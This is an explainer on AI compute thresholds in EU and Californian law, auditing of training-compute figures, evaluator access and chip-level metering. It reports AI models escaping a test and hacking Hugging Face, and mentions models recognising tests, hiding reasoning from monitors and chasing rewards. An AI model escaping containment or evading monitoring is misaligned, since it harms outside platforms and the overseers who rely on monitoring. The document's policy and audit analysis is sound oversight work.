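The estimate fell by a factor of four, to below the American threshold, because of one sentence from the company. Nesov also guesses that Fable 5, a larger model, may have taken about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that Anthropic's next big run could take about 1.5 × 10^27. If so, Sacks's figure would fit the models of 2027 better than those Anthropic had released.

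Each figure also supports the argument of the person who gave it. A high total makes a threshold of 10^25 look absurd, while a low total makes Anthropic look efficient and supports a lower threshold. McCandlish acknowledges, though, that a lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers.

The disagreement over whether to raise or lower the threshold is partly about aims. Someone who wants rules for only the few richest developers should raise it as training budgets grow, while someone who wants rules for every model above a certain level of ability should lower it as algorithms improve. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at 35% of its peak, 10^25 FLOP costs about $16 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. At the same rate, 10^26 FLOP costs about $160 million and 10^27 about $1.6 billion.

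Combining a 10^25 FLOP threshold with a revenue limit like SB 53's $500 million would exempt most startups and answer much of Sacks's objection. It wouldn't help companies whose revenue passes the limit while they still train fairly small models.

### Who can change the number

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, without a new law, to account for changes such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The threshold was still 10^25 in December 2026.

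California's law gives officials less power. An early draft of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. Under the final text, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and sends recommendations to the Legislature. The first review is due by 1 January 2027. The compute threshold stays at 10^26 unless the Legislature changes it.

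The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria can conflict. A developer can forecast its training compute early, but outsiders can rarely confirm the total. Outsiders can test a released model's abilities, but the developer doesn't know those abilities before training. The department must also consider similar thresholds elsewhere and align with any definition in federal law as far as that suits the state law's purposes. If Congress adopted 10^25, California would have a strong reason to follow.

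The public evidence for the first review may already be out of date. The California Department of Technology accepted comments through its online form until 1 June 2026, before Anthropic began recommending 10^25 and six months before McCandlish's statement. It also told people not to submit confidential or proprietary information through the form, and most developers treat their training totals as confidential or proprietary. The department can still consider later developments, since under the law it is supposed to assess recent evidence.

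New York and Illinois wrote the 10^26 threshold into their own laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, describes both laws as inspired by California's SB 53. If California changed its threshold, theirs would stay the same, and a company could be a frontier developer in one state but not in another.

Some proposals would make updates easier. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation". It also lists tests based on a company's valuation, funding, research spending, revenue and number of AI staff, so the compute figure matters less.

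If Anthropic's draft federal bill passed, probably only Congress could change its compute threshold. In thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the commentator Charlie Bullock says that the power to make new rules is "almost nonexistent" in the bill but very strong in the rival FRONTIER Act. He sees a reason for caution about such powers, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them.

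| Rule | Who can change the compute line | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission, by delegated act | Still 10^25 |
| California SB 53 | Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Still 10^26 |
| New York and Illinois laws | Each state separately | Still 10^26 |
| California ballot initiative | A commission, by regulation | Proposed, at 10^26 |
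| Anthropic's federal bill | Probably only Congress | Proposed, at 10^25 |
| Company frameworks | The company | Companies revise them often |

A slow procedure matters more when algorithms improve quickly. Nesov guesses that training methods that became available in 2026 give about three times as much effective compute from the same FLOP. If the Legislature acted on the department's advice in 2027 and the change took effect by default in January 2028, 19 months would have passed since the comment deadline. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP at the deadline would need only about 1.8 × 10^25 by then.

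Lawmakers could move faster by passing the change with a two-thirds vote, which would make it take effect immediately. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses (Wiblin, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*). Lawmakers could also attach the change to the state budget, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

### The Hugging Face break-in and California's November report

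In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The company counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July by two models, only one of them publicly released, according to a Politico article quoted in a California State Assembly analysis of the incident.

McCandlish says that relying on the 10^26 FLOP threshold alone left the break-in outside regulation. SB 53 uses that threshold to define a frontier model, and it requires large developers to write a safety framework for their frontier models. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would fall outside that requirement even if it could hack as well as one above the threshold. McCandlish's claim is hard to check without the training compute totals of the models involved, which Anthropic can't see either.

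OpenAI's reaction also points to a gap in the law. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

California's November recommendations came from a separate review that Governor Newsom ordered in September 2026. In its announcement, his office gave as background "dozens of recent incidents" in which AI models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The main proposal on coverage is that the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies, so that a developer's duty to meet them would depend much less on whether its models had used 10^26 operations.

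The compute threshold could remain. As CalMatters describes the recommendations, only developers of "large AI systems" would have to show they can shut their models down. Lawmakers would need to define "large", and if they reused the 10^26 threshold, developers of capable models below it could be exempt from that duty too.

### Thresholds measured from an earlier model

The effective-compute triggers in company frameworks, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind in 2024, move with the company's own progress.

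To estimate the adjustment for better algorithms, a developer can train small models with its old and new methods and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss, meaning the same average error in predicting text:

efficiency gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

A relative threshold can respond to better algorithms when a fixed one doesn't. Suppose the old method needs 3 × 10^23 FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 10^23, a threefold gain. If the company last assessed a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a new run of 4 × 10^25 counts as 1.2 × 10^26 and reaches a fourfold trigger. The raw total has grown by only a third and is well below California's threshold.

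The estimate can be wrong because a gain measured on small models may not hold at full scale, and because loss after pre-training doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds later. According to figures published by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic uses, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A trigger based on loss alone would have treated the three models as roughly the same.

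Most frameworks now centre on what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of twelve companies' policies, found that nine set capability thresholds and nine specified when or how often to run tests, usually during training, before deployment and afterwards. All twelve included a process for updating the policy, so companies can also replace a trigger that has become inconvenient.

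The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly guards against outdated risk tiers. METR quotes the code's rule that companies must define risk tiers by capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. When a model reaches the top tier, the company has to add another.

### How a wrong baseline delays a test

Suppose a company must run a full assessment when a model's effective compute reaches four times that of the last model it assessed. The last assessed model used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the company recorded 3 × 10^25 because its engineers assumed that the chips ran at 50% of their peak when the true rate was 33%. The company measures utilisation properly for later models. Effective compute doubles every six months, and the company releases a model every four months.

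| Months since the assessment | Effective compute | Multiple of the true baseline | Multiple of the recorded baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 8.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 6.3 | 4.2 |

The company should assess the model it releases after 12 months. Its records put that model at only 2.7 times the baseline, so the company releases it without a full assessment and tests the next one. By then effective compute has grown more than sixfold. This delay happens even though nobody has lied and the figures for the new models are all correct.

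Without fixed release dates, the delay would be the doubling time times the base-2 logarithm of the error, here 6 × log₂(1.5), or about 3.5 months. This delay doesn't depend on the size of the trigger, so a company with a sixfold trigger would be just as late.

The mistake comes from mixing two methods. If the engineers had assumed 50% for every model, all the totals would be 1.5 times too high, but the multiples would still be right. A company that improves its measurements therefore has to recalculate the old baseline too, and keep the records needed to do so.

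A company can also move the baseline by accident. If engineers compare each new model with its predecessor instead of the last model they fully assessed, three releases that each grow by a factor of 2.5 will not reach a fourfold trigger, although the total growth is almost sixteenfold.

The public baseline can also lag behind the models a company uses internally. Anthropic's published charts include three models from August, September and November 2026 that it hadn't released. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the charts, the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

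### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick for AI companies. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 25% on average, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two measures rank models in the same order.

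Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and for an unreleased model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal, under which companies would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models' behaviour.

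Loss is appealing because it reflects better algorithms and data as well as more compute. If a company trains a better base model with the same FLOP, the loss falls. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, includes a comment from a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus and was speaking in a personal capacity, calling perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

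Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures. He welcomed the disclosure and considers loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The clearest evidence is his comparison of OpenAI's loss figures with capability scores, in ITHome (IT之家)'s *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
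| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If the companies had set a limit at a pre-training loss of 0.88, GPT-4.5 would have crossed it and o3 would not, although o3 scored 12 points higher. OpenAI's reasoning models gained their abilities mainly from reinforcement learning, which pre-training loss doesn't measure.

thezvi reads OpenAI's chart as showing that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart, and that pre-training began to improve quickly again only with GPT-5.3. This fits Caputo's warning in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (early 2025) that laws on frontier AI assume more capable models come from bigger pre-training runs, while companies were turning to other methods. The recent improvement suggests that pre-training still matters, so a measure that ignores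 either pre-training or later training can become misleading within a year or two.

Loss figures from different companies are also hard to compare. Companies split text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If one company's tokens average four characters and another's average five, the second company's model will have a 25% higher loss per token even if both models predict text equally well per character. Measuring loss per character on the same text would fix this, but a common test text brings other problems. The sample OpenAI used was small, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of its curve is partly an artefact of measurement. The blogger thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

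Kaplan also warns that companies could easily game loss once a limit depended on it. For example, a company close to a limit could train less on the kind of text in the test, which would make the model look weaker than it is. It could also stop pre-training just short of the limit and make up the difference with reinforcement learning.

He thinks that shift would be bad for safety because badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what its developers intended. In Anthropic's recent tests, models with larger pre-training runs had lower misalignment scores, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that this trend is harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. He also concedes that stronger base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor and supports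 Pachocki's concern about pre-training.

Kaplan would combine several measures instead. Companies would run benchmarks on finished models, test directly whether a model can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up their research. They would also host outside auditors and wait a while before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor. This would probably be harder to game than a single number, but it would also be harder to write into law, since someone would have to decide what to do when the measures gave conflicting results.

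### The case for keeping a simple compute line

The strongest argument for a fixed compute threshold is still that it can serve as a first filter. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article, defends a two-stage system in which the threshold determines which models are tested and the test results determine any restrictions. Testing every new model for dangerous abilities would be expensive and would hurt startups most. Other possible filters also have problems. User numbers, for example, are available only after release, which is too late to prevent some harms.

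The article assumed that companies would develop dangerous abilities first in the models they trained with the most compute. McCandlish's statement weakens that assumption, at least for a threshold of 10^26. The article's remedy for models like o1 would still work. Regulators could also cover models whose abilities match those of models above the threshold, though the article calls this "a bit of a fudge".

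A threshold used as a filter is better set too low than too high, because one that is too high may leave a dangerous model untested. If it is too low, some developers pay for tests they didn't need. Running AISI's 71 hacking tasks at the larger budget and Fable 5.2's prices would cost at least $142,000, about 1% of the $16 million that a 10^25 FLOP run might cost. Audits, security and paperwork would add to that, and Sacks is right that large companies can absorb such costs more easily.

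Where a threshold is set also affects how accurate developers' figures need to be. If many leading models were trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a threshold of 10^26 falls within that range, and ordinary errors in assumed utilisation can decide whether the law applies. If the threshold were 10^25, a developer that had used 10^26 would have to understate its total tenfold to avoid the law, and outside estimates can sometimes expose an error that large. The borderline cases would then be smaller developers near 10^25.

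## How do auditors find stale or inconsistent figures?

Auditors find stale or inconsistent figures by recalculating them, comparing them with other parties' records, and checking which date and model version they describe. Financial auditors do this routinely, but hardly anyone has done it for AI compute. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI mostly study how models behave. The European Commission's AI Office can demand a developer's compute records but doesn't have to, and no other audit programme clearly covers those records.

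### What each test catches

| Test | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the figure from its inputs | Slips in arithmetic, wrong units, the wrong parameter count | False inputs, and work that nobody listed |
| Compare it with job logs | Training that engineers ran but left out of the total | Jobs outside the logging system |
| Compare the logs with cloud invoices | Rented chip-hours missing from the logs | Chips the company owns, or rents from a provider it didn't mention |
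| Compare the logs with chip purchases and leases | Whole clusters missing from the accounts | What the chips were doing |
| Compare the logs with power meters | Chips that ran while the log had them idle | The difference between training and serving customers |
| Compare spending with securities filings | Totals that don't fit what the company told investors | Errors about a single model, since filings give company-wide amounts |
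| Check the date and model version | A figure that describes an earlier version | A figure that was wrong from the start |
| Compare it with earlier reports | Unexplained jumps and changed definitions | An error repeated in every report |
| Sample entries and trace each to its source | Work under the wrong label | Rare mislabelling, and anything nobody logged |

Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could compare a developer's chip-hour and token-based compute estimates, and make a third estimate from the energy that training used. The AI Act already requires developers to document compute, training time and energy. For example, six million H100-hours should use at most about 12 gigawatt-hours, at 2.03 kW per chip for the whole site. If the developer's documentation gives 20 gigawatt-hours, either the energy figure covers other work or the reported hours are too low. But the developer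 supplies all these numbers, so the comparison can't catch a developer that altered them consistently.

Cloud companies have their own billing records and know how fast the connections between the rented chips were. Tens of thousands of closely linked chips rented for weeks suggest a large training run. Erben and colleagues warn that such data gives only an upper limit on the size of the run, and that a developer can split its training between several cloud companies. The check is also weaker if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same corporate group. Around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so EU officials would often need help from foreign governments. They would not need that help if developers voluntarily asked their cloud provider for the data and handed it over as proof.

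Auditors also have to decide how large a mismatch deserves attention. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between two estimates as evidence of non-compliance, and note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. The tenfold standard is sensible for suspecting fraud but far too loose for a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, because the EU threshold is only 25% higher. In that case, the auditor has to explain the gap between estimates item by item.

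### A worked audit

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model in March and documents its training compute as 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission accepts a 30% margin, so the true total could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, which means the model could be above or below the 10^25 threshold. An auditor arrives in October to determine which.

The auditor starts by redoing the sum. The model has 133 billion parameters, and the developer reports 10 trillion training tokens:

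6 × 133 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP

The arithmetic is right, but the token count could be wrong. The training log provides a check on it, because it records 6.0 million H100-hours and an average speed of 463 tokens per chip per second:

6.0 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 463 ≈ 10 trillion tokens

At the usual 20% to 60% of peak speed, 6.0 million H100-hours could mean anything from 4.3 × 10^24 to 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP, so the hours alone would not have determined the total. The recorded speed implies 37.5% of peak, which is ordinary.

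The auditor then adds up the cloud company's invoices for January to March and gets 7.5 million H100-hours, 1.5 million more than the main run used. Other jobs in the job log account for most of the difference.

| Work | H100-hours | Share of peak speed | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6.0 million | 37.5% | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning before release | 0.9 million | 25% | 0.8 × 10^24 |
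| Model tests and exploratory research | 0.4 million | Not needed | Excluded by the Commission's rules |
| Billed hours with no matching job | 0.2 million | Unknown | Unknown |

The developer had reported only the main run. Compute used for reinforcement learning also counts, and adding it gives a total of 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, 10% above the documented figure. The documentation is therefore incomplete, but the error is within the Commission's margin and the model is below the threshold.

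This conclusion depends on the 0.6 million hours in the last two rows. If all of them had gone into training at the speed of the main run, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24. To reach 10^25, the chips would have had to run at about 57% of peak, which is near the top of the usual range but possible. So the auditor samples jobs from the 0.4 million hours recorded as tests, choosing larger jobs more often, and reads the code to check that each one was a test. For the 0.2 million unmatched hours, the auditor asks the cloud company whether the chips were busy.

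A second cloud account would be harder to find. At the speed of the main run, another 0.9 million hours of training would take the model over the threshold. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $1.8 million. The auditor can search the company's records for a payment of that size to another provider, but free credits from an investor or chips borrowed from a partner might leave no payment.

### Adding the later fine-tuning

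The documentation describes the March model, but by October customers are using a later version. The auditor searches the job log for work that started from the released weights and finds 2.4 million H100-hours of fine-tuning between April and September. At 25% of peak speed, that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP:

8.0 × 10^24 + 0.8 × 10^24 + 2.1 × 10^24 = 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is now over the threshold, and would be under it only if the reinforcement learning and fine-tuning had run at less than about 17% of peak. If the developer spread the fine-tuning evenly over the six months, the total passed 10^25 in July, and the developer had at most two weeks from then to notify the Commission. The March figure was within the accepted margin when the developer recorded it, but by October the true total was 36% higher.

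A figure can also be out of date on the day of release, because developers estimate it before a training run that typically takes two to six months, according to Erben and colleagues. If nobody updates the estimate, the documentation describes the planned run instead of the actual one. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers include the shortest and longest planned training times and the expected utilisation in their notifications to the Commission, which an auditor could later compare with what actually happened.

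Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop holding. For example, if an auditor had examined the invented model in March and made the finding valid only until further training reached 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, it would have lapsed in July. They also suggest that auditors develop statistical signatures of the models they test, to confirm that customers are getting the same ones.

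### Two Anthropic figures that METR rechecked

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI is speeding up its work can go wrong in the same ways as compute figures, and METR has applied some of these tests to them.

Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR estimated 1.9 times and said its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The two estimates are compatible, since the 95% range around METR's figure is 1.5 to 2.8, but the 1.7 figure leaves out the latest data.

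The other figure was the speed-up from AI, which Anthropic's public risk report in August described as large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

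The public wording was consistent with the company's best estimate but hid how close the judgment was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders could not recalculate the estimate because they had only the public wording.

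### How many published claims can anyone check?

Developers often publish too little information for auditors to check claims about their AI models. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* (2026) examined 61 claims about model performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Chaudhury used a six-field rubric to assess whether a reader could confirm each claim using only the information released with it, and found that 21%, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable.

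The main reasons for failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of how the developer ran the test, and lack of access to the setting in which it ran. The same problems can affect a compute figure. "We trained the model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP" is ambiguous unless the developer states whether that includes reinforcement learning. A description of the method is incomplete without the number format and the utilisation rate. Even with a full description, an outsider lacks the job logs.

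Chaudhury presents the study as a proof of concept, and 61 claims is a small sample. If they were a random draw from all such claims, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. In a larger study, *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule used a different standard to grade 412 claims from model cards on Hugging Face and from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project, and rated 38.1% as well supported and 20.1% as unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported. A claim can be well supported even if a reader can't reproduce it, so the two studies don't necessarily disagree.

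### What evaluators can see in December 2026

Brundage and colleagues divide AI audits into four levels of assurance. At the first, which takes a few weeks or months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000, auditors test the model and rely largely on the company's own statements for everything else. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors also see samples of training logs and records of how the company divides its compute. Auditors at this level could do much of the worked audit above, but they couldn't detect a hidden training run.

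Detecting a large hidden run requires the third level of audit, in which auditors work with the company for several years and track all of its compute. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that this could cost several million dollars a year and might become feasible in early 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily. At the lower levels, they expect auditors will probably have to take claims about compute on trust.

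METR has probably come closest to an outside check of a company's compute. Between 12 August and 29 October, its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data on training, compute and unreleased models. They were confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the recent acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This finding is about a trend, so it doesn't confirm the total for any one model. If Anthropic had overstated every model's compute by 50%, the growth rate would be the same.

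Readers can't check the finding either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make it "harder for others to check METR's work" but thought they were the right decision, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

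METR also has a longer-term arrangement at Anthropic. Six of its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Without architecture details such as the parameter count, an evaluator can't calculate FLOP from a model's design and has to rely on chip-hours.

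Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material the company can't publish. An evaluator might therefore confirm that a compute total was right without being allowed to publish it. That would be enough for a threshold, where the public mainly needs to know whether the model is above or below it.

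In November, OpenAI announced agreements that give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to resources such as saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The list doesn't mention compute records. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that published compute figures tend to leave out, but its task is to assess the model's alignment and OpenAI's monitoring.

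The terms would also make it hard to follow up a suspicious number. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages might show, for example, that engineers had filed a training job under "research". Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that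 it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

### Mandates and penalties

Much of this access is voluntary. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire theirs by 31 December, Reuters reported that day. OpenAI describes its commitment under the accord as independent assessments of its "safety controls", which wouldn't obviously include a FLOP total.

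Two new California laws deal with AI auditing, according to Random Lengths News. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety and risk, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Neither seems to be aimed at compute figures. However, AB 1405 covers auditors who assess compliance with state law, and SB 53 applies only to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations, so a registered auditor could reasonably ask for a developer's calculation of its total. The state's November recommendations would require independent testing and verification at every stage of training, but they aren't law.

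The EU comes closest to a real mandate. Erben and colleagues note that Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request a developer's compute documentation and further information. In the worked audit, officials could ask for the token count, the training log and the invoices. This power covers model developers, so officials would depend on cloud companies to share their own records voluntarily. The Act also requires developers to keep their documentation up to date, so leaving the March figure in place until October would probably breach it.

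Under Article 101 of the AI Act, a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. Because negligence is enough, a developer could be fined for sending officials an old figure without checking it.

American penalties are much smaller. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. Its ban on false statements, like the one in the Illinois law, doesn't clearly cover a wrong compute total unless the company puts the figure in its safety framework, as Dean and Larsen propose. False statements to investors can bring larger penalties, but securities filings rarely give compute for individual models.

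### What nuclear inspectors do when the books don't balance

Nuclear material accounting has a rule that AI audits lack: an unexplained discrepancy is itself a reason to investigate. Plants that handle plutonium or enriched uranium take stock at regular intervals and calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

In nuclear material accounting, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. If the difference is larger than measurement error can explain, the operator and the inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have to find out why, even if nobody suspects theft. The inspectors also weigh and sample material themselves instead of relying on the operator's figures.

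An auditor could do a similar calculation for compute by subtracting logged and idle chip-hours from a company's available chip-hours. In the worked audit, 0.2 million chip-hours were left unexplained, and about 0.9 million would have been needed to push the model over the threshold. A regulator could therefore base the trigger for an inquiry on how far the reported figure is from the threshold, so that a developer reporting 8 × 10^24 FLOP would have to explain smaller gaps than one reporting 10^24 FLOP.

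This works less well for large companies, as nuclear inspectors have found with large plants. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the agency treats as enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. A company that runs 100,000 H100s all year has 876 million chip-hours to account for. If its logs missed 1% of them, the unlogged compute would be about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at the 37.5% utilisation in the worked audit, enough for a training run above the EU threshold.

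Inspectors can also reweigh plutonium if they doubt the first result, but compute auditors can't remeasure chip-hours that have already been used. Unless the chips keep a reliable log, auditors have to work with what the company and its suppliers recorded at the time.

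## Can chips or cryptography measure compute without trusting the company?

Neither chips nor cryptography can yet measure the compute used in a frontier training run without trusting the company. Engineers have designed chips that would count their own operations and sign the total, and cryptographers have designed proofs that a run happened as the developer described it, but neither has been used at that scale. Power meters and the sensors built into AI chips are closer to use. Their readings can usually distinguish training from other work, but give only a loose limit on how many operations could have taken place.

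### Declared and undeclared runs

If a developer saved copies of the model during a declared training run, an auditor can check the run by repeating the work between two copies and seeing whether the result matches. The auditor can't do this for an undeclared run. To rule one out, the auditor would have to know about every chip that could have hosted it and what each chip was doing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides that harder task in two. Inspectors must account for all the compute at known data centres, and they must establish that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Better instruments help with the first part, but inspectors can't install them at sites they haven't found.

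*How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to their owners. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Satellite images reliably reveal sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. At 35% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 33 days to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 11 months to pass the American one.

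### Chips that count their own operations

Nvidia's H100 already has internal counters for operations, memory accesses and power. Nvidia built them for debugging. Ansari considers them good enough for domestic rules when the operator cooperates, but the weakest option when it doesn't.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose something stronger. A small "guarantee processor" would sit between each AI chip and the rest of the cluster, inside a case that shows signs of tampering. Together the processors would keep the count like this:

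1. Each AI chip restarts, which clears its memory. Its guarantee processor creates a new ID and sets that ID's count to zero.
2. The count rises as the chip performs operations.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches a log with the latest count for every chip whose work could have influenced that data.
4. The receiving processor adds any new IDs to its own log. For IDs it already has, it keeps the higher count.
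5. When data leaves the cluster, the processor attaches a signed certificate of the log.

Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B's total would be 3,000, including A's 2,000. A would then add that 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With separate entries, A records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000.

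Data from outside the cluster may contain the results of earlier computing, so the processors would also record a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of that data. An auditor could then confirm where the data came from.

The log is only about 30 megabytes for a cluster of a million chips. A record of every operation would be far harder to handle, because it would grow by about a gigabyte per second for 100,000 chips. The main running overhead comes from encrypting data and logs in transit. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on the H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting its memory traffic about 11%. Nobody has measured either figure on a working system.

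The design is still only a proposal. Ansari cites an assessment that found no functional prototype of any on-chip meter. Petrie and Aarne estimate that outside development would cost $10 million to $100 million. They also estimate that if chipmakers built the processor into new chips, it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to design the change and displace older chips from frontier work. Adding the processor to existing chips, perhaps through a modified network card, would be quicker, but the processor would then be easier to separate from the chip.

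Even a perfect counter wouldn't directly produce the legal figure. The European Commission's rules exclude some operations it would count and include others it could miss, such as those used to generate synthetic text that is later discarded. An auditor would still need to know what each job was for.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes between proofs that a particular model produced an answer, proofs that each training step followed the declared procedure, and proofs that training had a given property. Compute totals depend on the training steps, which also take the most computation to prove.

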